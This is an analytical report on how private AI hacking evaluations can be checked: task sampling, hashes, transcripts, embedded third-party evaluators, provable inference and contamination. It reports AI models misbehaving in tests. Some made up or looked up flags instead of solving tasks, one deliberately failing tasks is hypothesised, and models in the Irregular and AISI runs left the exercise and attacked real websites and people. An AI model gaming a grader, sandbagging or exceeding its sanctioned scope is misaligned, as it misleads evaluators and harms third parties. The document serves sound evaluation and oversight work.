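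Outsiders have also rebuilt the test. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench* packages it for a standard evaluation tool and changes the default scoring of runs that end with nothing submitted for grading. These runs score zero in the settings closest to the original, but the new default records an error so that a refusal or a technical failure is not mistaken for a lack of skill.

The most important result, and the hardest to check, is that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the eight public models achieved full code execution on any bug in the same harness, although GPT-5.5 did on one bug with OpenAI's own Codex tool. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic. They say the company supplied credits but was not involved in the measurements or their interpretation.

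The published transcripts do not include the Mythos Preview runs. Epoch had to copy the averages for each bug from the benchmark's website to get results for the April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners. Outsiders can still inspect the bugs and the grader, which is more than a private test allows, but they cannot see how the model reached its score.

The bugs are public, and people have written about how to exploit them. Lee and Brumley point out that the grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit with a copied address fails. But an exploit could still pass if the model remembered a published method for finding the addresses each round. The Decoder reports that Lee, who has found more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the Mythos transcripts one by one and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. His reading is valuable evidence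 from outside Anthropic, but other experts cannot repeat it.

Lee and Brumley also ran an automated audit for rule-breaking and report that none of the violations it found earned credit. The audit covered 615 runs, but their main comparison had 1,107 (nine models, each given three attempts at each of 41 bugs), so nearly half are missing from the audit figures. They do not specify which runs they audited. Five models would account for exactly 615 runs, and five of the nine come from companies other than Anthropic. If those were the five, the audit figures exclude Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

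Re-running the 123 attempts in the main comparison with GPT-5.5 would cost about $6,300 at the average price Lee and Brumley report, and the test environments would need up to three terabytes of storage. The same attempts with Mythos Preview would cost about $25,000. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but it would also need access to the April version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to participants in its Project Glasswing security programme and a few evaluators.

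## The case for partial disclosure: what can be shown without giving away the tasks

*ExploitBench* published its tasks but not the transcripts behind its most striking result. An evaluator can do roughly the reverse, keeping most tasks private while publishing a good deal about the test. The fullest official advice on what to publish comes from CAISI, which in late 2025 recommended that other evaluators share transcripts so that outsiders can look for cheating and confirm that conditions were consistent. Evaluators who want to preserve a held-out test set can share data for a representative subset of tasks. Those who cannot share transcripts at all, for commercial reasons or because the benchmark is private, can still publish their run configurations and explain how they reviewed the transcripts.

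CAISI does not specify how large the subset should be or who should choose it. Both affect how much an outsider can learn.

### A sample of the tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 200 private tasks and publishes 20 of them, drawn at random. Outsiders can then start the servers, test the graders, look for exposed flags, and judge whether the tasks measure the skill the evaluator says they measure. The evaluator can no longer rely on those 20 for testing, since later models may be trained on them. The other 180 remain private, although the published tasks reveal their style and developers can practise on similar ones.

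A sample of 20 tasks is good at revealing common faults. In NYU CTF Bench, 10% of the tasks were faulty. At that rate, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the sample has an 88% chance of containing at least one faulty task. (The exact figure for a set of 200 is 89%, because no task is drawn twice.) An inspector who recognises only half of the faulty tasks has a 64% chance of finding at least one.

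A clean sample is weaker evidence. If 14% of the tasks were faulty, a random sample of 20 would still contain no faulty tasks about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of 20 only rules out fault rates above 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 clean tasks, which is more than many cyber test sets contain. A random sample may also include few of the hardest tasks. Google DeepMind's set of 50 had 12 hard tasks, so a random sample of ten would include two or three on average. An evaluator can fix this by sampling each difficulty level separately.

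The 88% figure assumes that the published tasks are drawn at random, so it doesn't apply if the evaluator chooses them. The evaluator could publish its cleanest tasks, and even honest staff would probably choose the ones they had checked most carefully. To prevent this, the evaluator can number its tasks and let an outsider or a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, decide which ones it must publish. It also has to lock the contents of every task before the draw, or it could repair a faulty one after learning that it had been drawn.

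### Hashes published in advance

An evaluator can commit to its tasks without revealing them by publishing a hash of each one. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. When the evaluator later publishes a task, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the earlier one. A match shows that the task existed in exactly that form when the evaluator published the hash.

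Hashes can also protect answers. XBOW, which sells AI-driven penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), lets customers hide a secret identifier in their application for its agents to find. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the program that coordinates the test receives only the identifier's location and SHA-256 hash. It checks what the agents return against the hash, so the agents cannot get the answer from the program. An evaluator could similarly publish a CTF task with a hash of its flag, so that outsiders could confirm a solve without the answer key. The flag would have to be long and random, because anyone can hash guesses at a short one until a guess matches.

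A hash doesn't show whether a task is sound, since a broken server or a faulty grader can be hashed too. It also doesn't show that the evaluator used the task in the reported test, or that nobody leaked it beforehand. An evaluator could even publish hashes for several versions of a test and later reveal only the version that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to name a single version before running the test.

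The evaluator should also publish hashes of the transcripts before the draw. Otherwise, it can rerun the chosen tasks until it gets transcripts it likes. If it refuses to release a chosen task because the exploit is dangerous, it should at least report the refusal. If it withholds 5 of the 20 chosen tasks for reasons unrelated to faults, the chance that the remaining 15 include at least one faulty task is still 79%.

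### Transcripts for the sample

The transcript of a successful attempt usually contains the solution, so publishing it gives away the task. It therefore makes sense to publish transcripts only for the sampled tasks. Those transcripts let outsiders check how the model got its score.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* shows how much can be learned from transcripts. Finding where the flag first appears is mechanical, but deciding whether a real attack came before it takes judgement. Two models judged this without reference solutions. Of 1,056 captured flags, 72.9% followed a demonstrated attack, and the agents had reasoned their way to another 10.9%. The remaining 16.2% were supported by neither an attack nor reasoning.

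In 151 of those unsupported cases, the model found the flag in the target environment without a demonstrated attack. Only 17 involved memory or looking up the answer. That count is probably too low, because a model that runs a remembered exploit against the target looks the same in a transcript as one that worked the exploit out. Still, a private task can expose its flag as easily as a public one, and a sample of transcripts would help outsiders find exposed flags.

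The transcripts of two of the attempts show problems that the scores alone do not. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target server, so it found the contest organisers' public repository and read the flag in a write-up. Both attempts counted as successes, although the test setup had failed each time.

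Material less revealing than full transcripts may not let outsiders check whether a flag came from an attack. One simple detector used keywords to classify the command that first produced the flag. It picked out 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could barely distinguish them. Summary statistics for each attempt did little better. The same command can be a legitimate step in an analysis or a way to read a flag left in the open, depending on what came before it. Blanking out the exploit to protect the task therefore also removes the evidence that outsiders need.

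Transcripts from a single model may not be enough either. Of the 196 tasks on which models captured the flag at least once, 40.3% had some captures that followed a demonstrated attack and some that did not. A task can therefore look sound in one model's transcript and still have a shortcut that another model finds.

Outsiders also need time to read what they receive. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 automated hacking systems and had more than 15 researchers spend four months reviewing over 1,500 logs. They found that 8 of the 13 open-source systems built for penetration testing had made up a flag on at least one task, for example by mistaking a string in a similar format for the real one. A grader would mark such an answer wrong without showing that the flag was made up.

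Some transcripts lack the information a reviewer needs. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored existing records of agents' runs on whether they had enough detail to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, four inputs that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. None of the records met the conditions for replaying a decision under altered circumstances. This is an exploratory study by a single author, and four inputs are weak evidence about evaluations in general. But an evaluator cannot publish what it never recorded, so it has to decide before the test what outsiders will need.

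### Settings, review methods and templates

An evaluator can publish the prompts, rules, tools, internet access and token budget it gave the model while revealing almost nothing about individual tasks. Outsiders still can't check the score itself, but they can check whether the rules were clear and run the same harness on public tasks to see whether it limits a model's performance.

CAISI gives a useful example of how to describe a review. It began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, and staff then went through the flagged transcripts and refined the criteria. CAISI now gives several models the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating, has each model review every transcript independently, and combines their verdicts. It also published the old and new wording of its faulty CVE-Bench rule, so readers can judge the correction.

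Readers would also want to know how often such a review is wrong. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample, and an evaluator could publish the rate of agreement without revealing any tasks. The network also advises evaluators who adjust a test as they go to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that record, readers of a final score cannot tell whether the evaluator tried one prompt or thirty. The guidance formally excludes tests of AI agents, which include most offensive cyber evaluations, but the network says many of the practices apply to them too.

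Reporting templates are meant to make omissions easier to spot. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short standard form. Developers state the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each capability, and give similar details for safety tests. The form also covers third-party assessments, giving the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link to the report. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to come with a procedure for challenging its claims, including a submission form, a team responsible for answering, and published timelines.

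Researchers filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. The card has no entries for safety tests or third-party assessments, and no metric for 6 of the model's 11 capability benchmarks. A reader can see these gaps in seconds, but would need much more time to find them in a long technical report.

The form suits sets of questions better than hacking tests. It has no separate fields for the harness, the token budget or internet access, although developers could add these in a footnote. An entry of "N.A." can mean either that nobody ran the test or that the developer withheld the result. A field listing what the evaluator withheld, and why, would be useful for private cyber evaluations.

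Governments are working on broader guidance. The third part of NIST's voluntary draft guide covers how to analyse and report results. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes general principles for all kinds of evaluation but acknowledges that disclosure norms will vary.

### Solutions on request

CAISI found that its AI reviewers were better at spotting shortcuts when they had the intended solutions. It suggests that benchmark developers distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format and consider sharing them only on request, to keep them out of training data and away from the models being tested.

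Someone who receives a solution can run it against the server and check whether it retrieves the flag. This would have settled the doubt about Irregular's unsolved scenarios, for example. Running the solution would not show whether a task also has an unintended shortcut.

Each additional recipient adds a risk of a leak, and even a careful recipient could cause one. A recipient who uses a commercial model to review transcripts sends the solutions to that model's developer, whose next model may be tested on the same tasks. The evaluator also decides whose requests to grant, so everyone else has to trust the people it chose.

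### Public, semi-private and private splits

An evaluator can divide its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets from the start, instead of releasing a sample after a test. Anyone can see the public tasks. The evaluator uses the semi-private tasks to test models that run on their developers' servers, so the developers receive the prompts and could keep them. It reserves the private tasks for models it can run on its own machines. NIST has begun a programme based on blind test data, though not for hacking. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that process both images and text.

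An evaluator can publish some tasks and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then inspect the public tasks and compare a model's published scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public set suggests that the model has seen the solutions to those tasks. This comparison works only if the evaluator assigned tasks to the sets at random, since otherwise the public tasks may be easier.

With small test sets, only a large gap between public and private scores can be distinguished from chance. Suppose there are 50 public and 50 private tasks, and a model scores near 50% on both. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is √(7.07² + 7.07²), or 10 points. Chance alone would keep the difference within about 20 points 95% of the time, so a gap would have to be at least that large to suggest a real difference.

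Many real leaks would be too small to notice. In the earlier example, leaking a fifth of the solutions would add only about 6 points to this model's public score. Even a true gap of 20 points would be detected only about half the time. For a 10-point gap to stand out, each part would need about 190 tasks, but Cybench has 40 in total and AISI's CTF set has 71.

Running more attempts per task helps only a little, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were placed in which part. Testing an older model, trained before the public tasks came out, on the same 100 tasks would help more. Any gap in the older model's scores must come from difficulty or chance, so an evaluator can use that gap to adjust the newer model's.

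### Publishing the tasks later

XBOW kept its tasks private at first and then released them all. In August 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) described how the company had commissioned 104 new tasks from penetration-testing firms to compare its system with professionals. The firms designed the tasks themselves from a list of vulnerability types to cover. Three months later, *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) announced that anyone could use the tasks. Waisman reported that XBOW's system had solved 85% of them, which he equated with what an experienced tester could achieve in a week.

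For those three months, outsiders had to trust the company. They could then inspect all the tasks and run their own tools on them, but to verify the 85% they still needed access to XBOW's system or full records of its runs. The delay protected the original result from leaks, because the system's models could not have trained on unpublished tasks, but it could not protect later results. XBOW added a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training data, and Waisman asked developers to respect it. Developers cannot use the marker to find copies or write-ups that leave it out.

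Peng and colleagues warn that choosing recent tasks can only delay contamination. They picked their own test tasks from XBOW's set to minimise contamination, but one of the models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, came out more than a year after the tasks did. By then, the tasks' novelty no longer offered much assurance against contamination.

Published tasks also stop working over time. The security vendor 0sec (2026) reported in April that 39 of the 104 tasks no longer built, and that repaired copies gave noticeably different scores for the same model. A tool that solves 60 tasks scores 58% out of 104 but 92% out of the 65 that still work. An evaluator that plans to release its tasks should therefore preserve the software they depend on, as *ExploitBench* did by pinning every component to a set date.

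An evaluator loses least by delaying release until strong models already solve every task, since it then has little use for the set. Outsiders could still use the tasks to judge the evaluator's past scores and the general quality of its work, although the evaluator may have to withhold any exploit that could help real attackers.

### Live contests

Instead of writing private tasks, an evaluator can also enter models in contests whose organisers have not yet released the tasks. *CTFusion* entered six combinations of model and harness under one team account. Lee and colleagues placed a program between the agents and the contest. Once one agent has solved a task, the program checks the other agents' flags itself, so they can still attempt the task without sending anything more to the organisers.

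Contest organisers write the tasks independently of the model's developer, and human teams attempt them at the same time as the model. Other evaluators can enter their own agents in the same contest. After the event ends, players post write-ups and outsiders can look for faults, but the tasks are no longer fresh.

The main drawback is that nobody can repeat the test under the original conditions. Lee and colleagues could not run each combination of model and harness often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty. For a combination that solved 9 of 176 live tasks (5.1%), the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 9%.

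Because the agents shared one account, the contest's scoreboard shows only what they solved as a team. Outsiders have to rely on the researchers' own logs, which are the only record of which agent solved what. Separate accounts would give outsiders an independent record but would distort the competition.

Lee and colleagues counted 192 online CTF contests between January and August 2025, at least 45 of which used CTFd, the platform their software supports. They recommend prioritizing live tests and using fixed benchmarks as a secondary measure. That would work for the skills that CTF tasks cover, but evaluators cannot use a typical online contest to test a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

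## The case for trusted third parties: letting a few outsiders check

Evaluators cannot use live contests to test a long attack on a network, and a published cyber range soon stops being a fair test. But an evaluator that keeps its tasks private can still show them to a few outsiders. Under an access agreement, a third-party evaluator (a body other than the developer) runs or checks tests on private material and reports its findings. Everyone else has to rely on that report, so it matters what the agreement allows the evaluator to do.

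### Four jobs for an outsider

An outsider can re-run the developer's private tasks, run its own, read the transcripts, or compare the published report with the underlying results, and each of these checks catches different errors.

To re-run a test, the outsider needs the tasks, the harness, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the developer reported 60% and the outsider gets 58%, the developer probably didn't miscalculate, pick its luckiest run or leave out a setting that mattered. But a re-run also repeats any flaws in the developer's method. A task with a broken server scores 0 both times, and one with an exposed flag scores 1. To find such flaws, the outsider also has to inspect the tasks, which takes longer and requires people who can hack.

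Tasks from an outside group, such as AISI or Irregular, are unlikely to share the faults of the developer's own tasks. Like any replication, they are better at confirming a skill than at ruling it out. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept more generally that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, and that they are often adequate for establishing narrow limits on what a model can do. But they argue that such tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective or that its capacity for catastrophe is bounded, because a model that hides something during a test leaves the same record as one with nothing to hide. A model that deliberately failed hacking tasks would create this problem.

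Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", even if it may be true, when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions or when the evidence does not justify drawing the claim from the test. By the first criterion, a score on private cyber tasks is fragile until an outsider gets access.

A reader of transcripts can often tell whether a model got a flag by solving the challenge, which automatic scoring can't show. Irregular, for example, counts a run as successful when the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's replies. But the reader may not know whether the developer left out some transcripts, such as those from an earlier batch of runs. An evaluator who works inside the company and can search its records has a better chance of finding out.

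Comparing a report with the results behind it has produced one of the more useful findings so far. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, compared the public and private versions of a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two versions side by side. Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

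The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A system card's chapter on hacking similarly condenses private results, so the same comparison should work there, though it would not show that the private results were right.

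Such a review can also change the public report. When METR examined Anthropic's February report, it saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR published both an original and an updated review, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update.

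Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state a safety claim and that an outside evaluator try to verify or falsify it and report publicly. Apollo had in mind the risk it studies, that models covertly work against their developers, but the design would also suit hacking tests. If a developer claimed that "this model cannot take over a network of this kind within 100 million tokens", the evaluator would know which tasks, settings and transcripts it needed to see.

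### Who has access now

AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Seth and Sankarapu find that outside verifiers can usually observe how a model behaves, but lack the access to its weights and internal activity needed to verify some safety claims. The American arrangements may soon change. In August 2026, the White House showed developers a new framework for evaluating models before release, but CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* cites media reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework.

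In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR has the highest tier of access.

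OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, one each with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the terms of each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, adds the length of Transluce's stay. The main terms at both companies are as follows.

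| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; METR publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
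| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a possible second study of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of these subjects is offensive hacking, although METR's access at Anthropic looks broad enough to include it. The agreements show that a developer can open its records to outsiders, but they do not yet give readers an outside check on a private cyber score.

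These arrangements are also not legally required. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Under it, the president encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

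California's SB 53 is binding, but it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Seth and Sankarapu point out that legislators left out the third-party safety determinations that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required. The frameworks themselves promise little outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving even an internal auditor. The scores cover only written commitments and predate the pledges of September 2026.

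### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic accepts this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under its independence criterion, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR comes close to meeting that standard. It relies on donations and takes no fee, although it accepts free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR used them mostly for data analysis during its work at Anthropic. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is a harder case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators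 had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

A large firm like Accenture could withstand losing a client, while a small nonprofit might struggle without free access. But Accenture has a joint business group at stake as well as an evaluation fee. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding about the August report is better evidence than Accenture's size that evaluators can be independent. Even METR needs an invitation, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an unpaid evaluator may still worry about whether the company will ask it back. A common fund, or a public body that assigned evaluators to developers, would address both the financial dependence and the need for an invitation, but someone would have to set it up.

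### What the evaluator may publish

In a report carried by CNA, Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The terms at Anthropic ended up looser. The company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

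A developer can let outsiders check its work and still withhold much of the evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study that began in August and was separate from the embedding programme, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. The agreement let METR disclose this, and METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

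Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. That argument is reasonable for training methods but weaker for hacking tests, because the evaluator could usually report scores, settings, fault rates and the number of transcripts it read without revealing how to build a better model. The exploits and the tasks would still have to stay private.

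Under its terms at OpenAI, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. The right is valuable because readers who know that an evaluator lacked some evidence can discount its conclusions, which would otherwise look firmer than they are.

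### Short visits and approved contacts

Most of the access windows are short and the teams are small. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Peng and colleagues needed four months to review their logs of 15 hacking systems, and a single developer's test programme may well produce more logs.

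Krell's point is a much stronger objection to a general verdict on a whole company than to a narrow check. Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 60% of 50 private tasks, with five attempts at each. Two people with access to the grader's records could recompute that figure in a day. They could then inspect the tasks and read a random 50 of the 250 transcripts in perhaps a few weeks. The timing of outsiders' access is harder to fix than the workload. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often received only the final version of a model shortly before release, and argues that testing this late misses dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally.

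Evaluators also need to talk to people who know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

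Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This would hamper an evaluator of hacking tests less than one studying a company's culture, because most of the evidence about hacking tests is in files. But the files may omit problems such as a misconfigured cyber range, which an evaluator would usually have to learn about from an engineer.

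### Trust in the checker

A reader who cannot see the evidence has to trust METR or AISI instead of Anthropic or OpenAI. Supporters reply that an evaluator without a product to sell has fewer reasons to slant its findings, and that its reputation depends on being right. That is a fair point about motive, but well-meaning evaluators also make mistakes. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second evaluator can repeat the first one's work, readers don't have to trust either of them completely.

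A second check helps only if it can catch faults that the first one misses. If two evaluators each independently miss half of the faults in a test, together they miss a quarter. But if both rely on the same contractor's environment, they may miss the same half. In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that they had been relying on the same contractor's environment.

### Tests that reached real systems

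On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed faults in cyber tests run by two of its outside testers, separate from the July incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the testers, Irregular, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the test environment to the internet. In one task, the target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular reported related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same environment.

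AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' underlying skill. In 10 of 122 runs, models from two developers went outside the exercise, taking 19 actions that AISI considered unsanctioned, some of them directed at real people. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

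The testers were the kind of trusted third party that this position recommends, and no outsider had inspected the faulty tests. It is unclear whether a second outsider would have caught the faults.

Irregular's fault looks easy to catch. A reviewer could have tried to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and looked up every invented domain name to see whether it was real. Both checks take minutes and require neither the solutions nor much skill. The reviewer would have to run them on the final version of the environment, because a later change could reconnect it to the internet. None of the four jobs includes such a check, and a re-run in the same environment would have exposed more real websites.

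AISI's case is less clear. AISI intended the internet to be open, so a reviewer would have known that it was. The reviewer would have had to judge whether the instructions were tight enough, and AISI wrote in its technical report that the need for clearer ones was not obvious in advance. Some critics thought it was, especially after Hugging Face. A cautious reviewer might have insisted on a list of permitted sites, but another might have approved the test as realistic.

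Reading transcripts would probably have exposed the behaviour, but only after the models had acted on real systems. Someone who read a random 20 of the 122 transcripts would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one of the ten affected runs. Monitoring during the test was more useful here than any later review, and AISI has said it will monitor its evaluations in real time.

AISI also published some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their own incidents. Those few lines of text were enough for the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no access himself, to examine AISI's account and reach his own view. In an interview for Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, he judged that the models had gone well beyond the scope of the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition.

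Faults like Irregular's can distort scores as well as cause harm. A model that attacks a real website by mistake is not working on its target, so its score may understate its skill. A model with unplanned internet access may find help that the evaluator thought was blocked, which could inflate its score. A third party that reviews a set-up for safety would therefore also be checking whether the score is reliable. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with its testers, and Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment.

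### Proving a score on hidden tasks

A mathematical proof could replace some of the trust by showing that a particular model got the stated score on particular hidden tasks. In principle, the developer could commit to its model by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, just as the evaluator can commit to its tasks and grading program with hashes. After the test, they would produce a proof that the committed model wrote the replies and that the committed grader awarded, say, 150 points out of 250. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or the tasks.

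Part of this now exists as a prototype called FlashProve, which researchers from Anthropic and several universities described in November 2026 in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The provider commits to a model once and can then prove that this model produced a given reply. The proof is a zkSNARK, which is short and reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that an outside evaluator currently cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers receive. The evaluator and the customers could confirm this by checking proofs against the same commitment.

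FlashProve requires a lot of computation. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, it needed roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, and it handled about 110 tokens per second on one high-end chip. At that rate, the chip would need more than five days to prove a hacking attempt that used AISI's full budget of 50 million tokens, and about a year to prove one such attempt at each of AISI's 71 CTF tasks. These estimates are rough and probably low, because the main benchmark used passages of 1,024 tokens and a hacking agent reads far longer ones. A large developer could spread the work over many chips.

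Another problem is that FlashProve works on a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while developers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A developer would have to run the test on the whole-number version or accept a looser check that proves less.

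FlashProve also covers only the model's replies. In a cyber range, the result depends on what other machines do when they run the model's commands. Secure hardware can cover the whole test with less computation. A processor runs the harness, the tasks and the grader in a protected area and signs a statement of which software it loaded. Readers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

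Neither a hash nor a proof can show that the tasks are any good, or rule out leaked solutions and unreported runs. A proof that the model scored 60% is valid even if the flag in 20 of the 50 tasks sits in a file that every model opens. Someone still has to open the tasks to find those exposed flags.

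## Do private tasks stay uncontaminated?

Keeping tasks private always reduces outside scrutiny, so it is worth doing only if it keeps the scores uncontaminated. That takes more than keeping the tasks off the internet, because a model can get help with a task even if nobody has published it.

### What secrecy blocks

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the safeguard each one gets past. It defines contamination broadly, to include answers that a model finds during the test. The table applies the five types to hacking tests.

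| Type | How the model gets help | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | It trained on the task itself | A write-up of a contest task | Keep the task private |
| Derivative | It trained on the material behind the task | A public report of the break-in that a scenario copies | Track sources, and write tasks that no single source answers |
| Temporal | It trained after the answer became known | A bug that someone disclosed after the evaluator wrote the task | Use only questions still open at the training cutoff |
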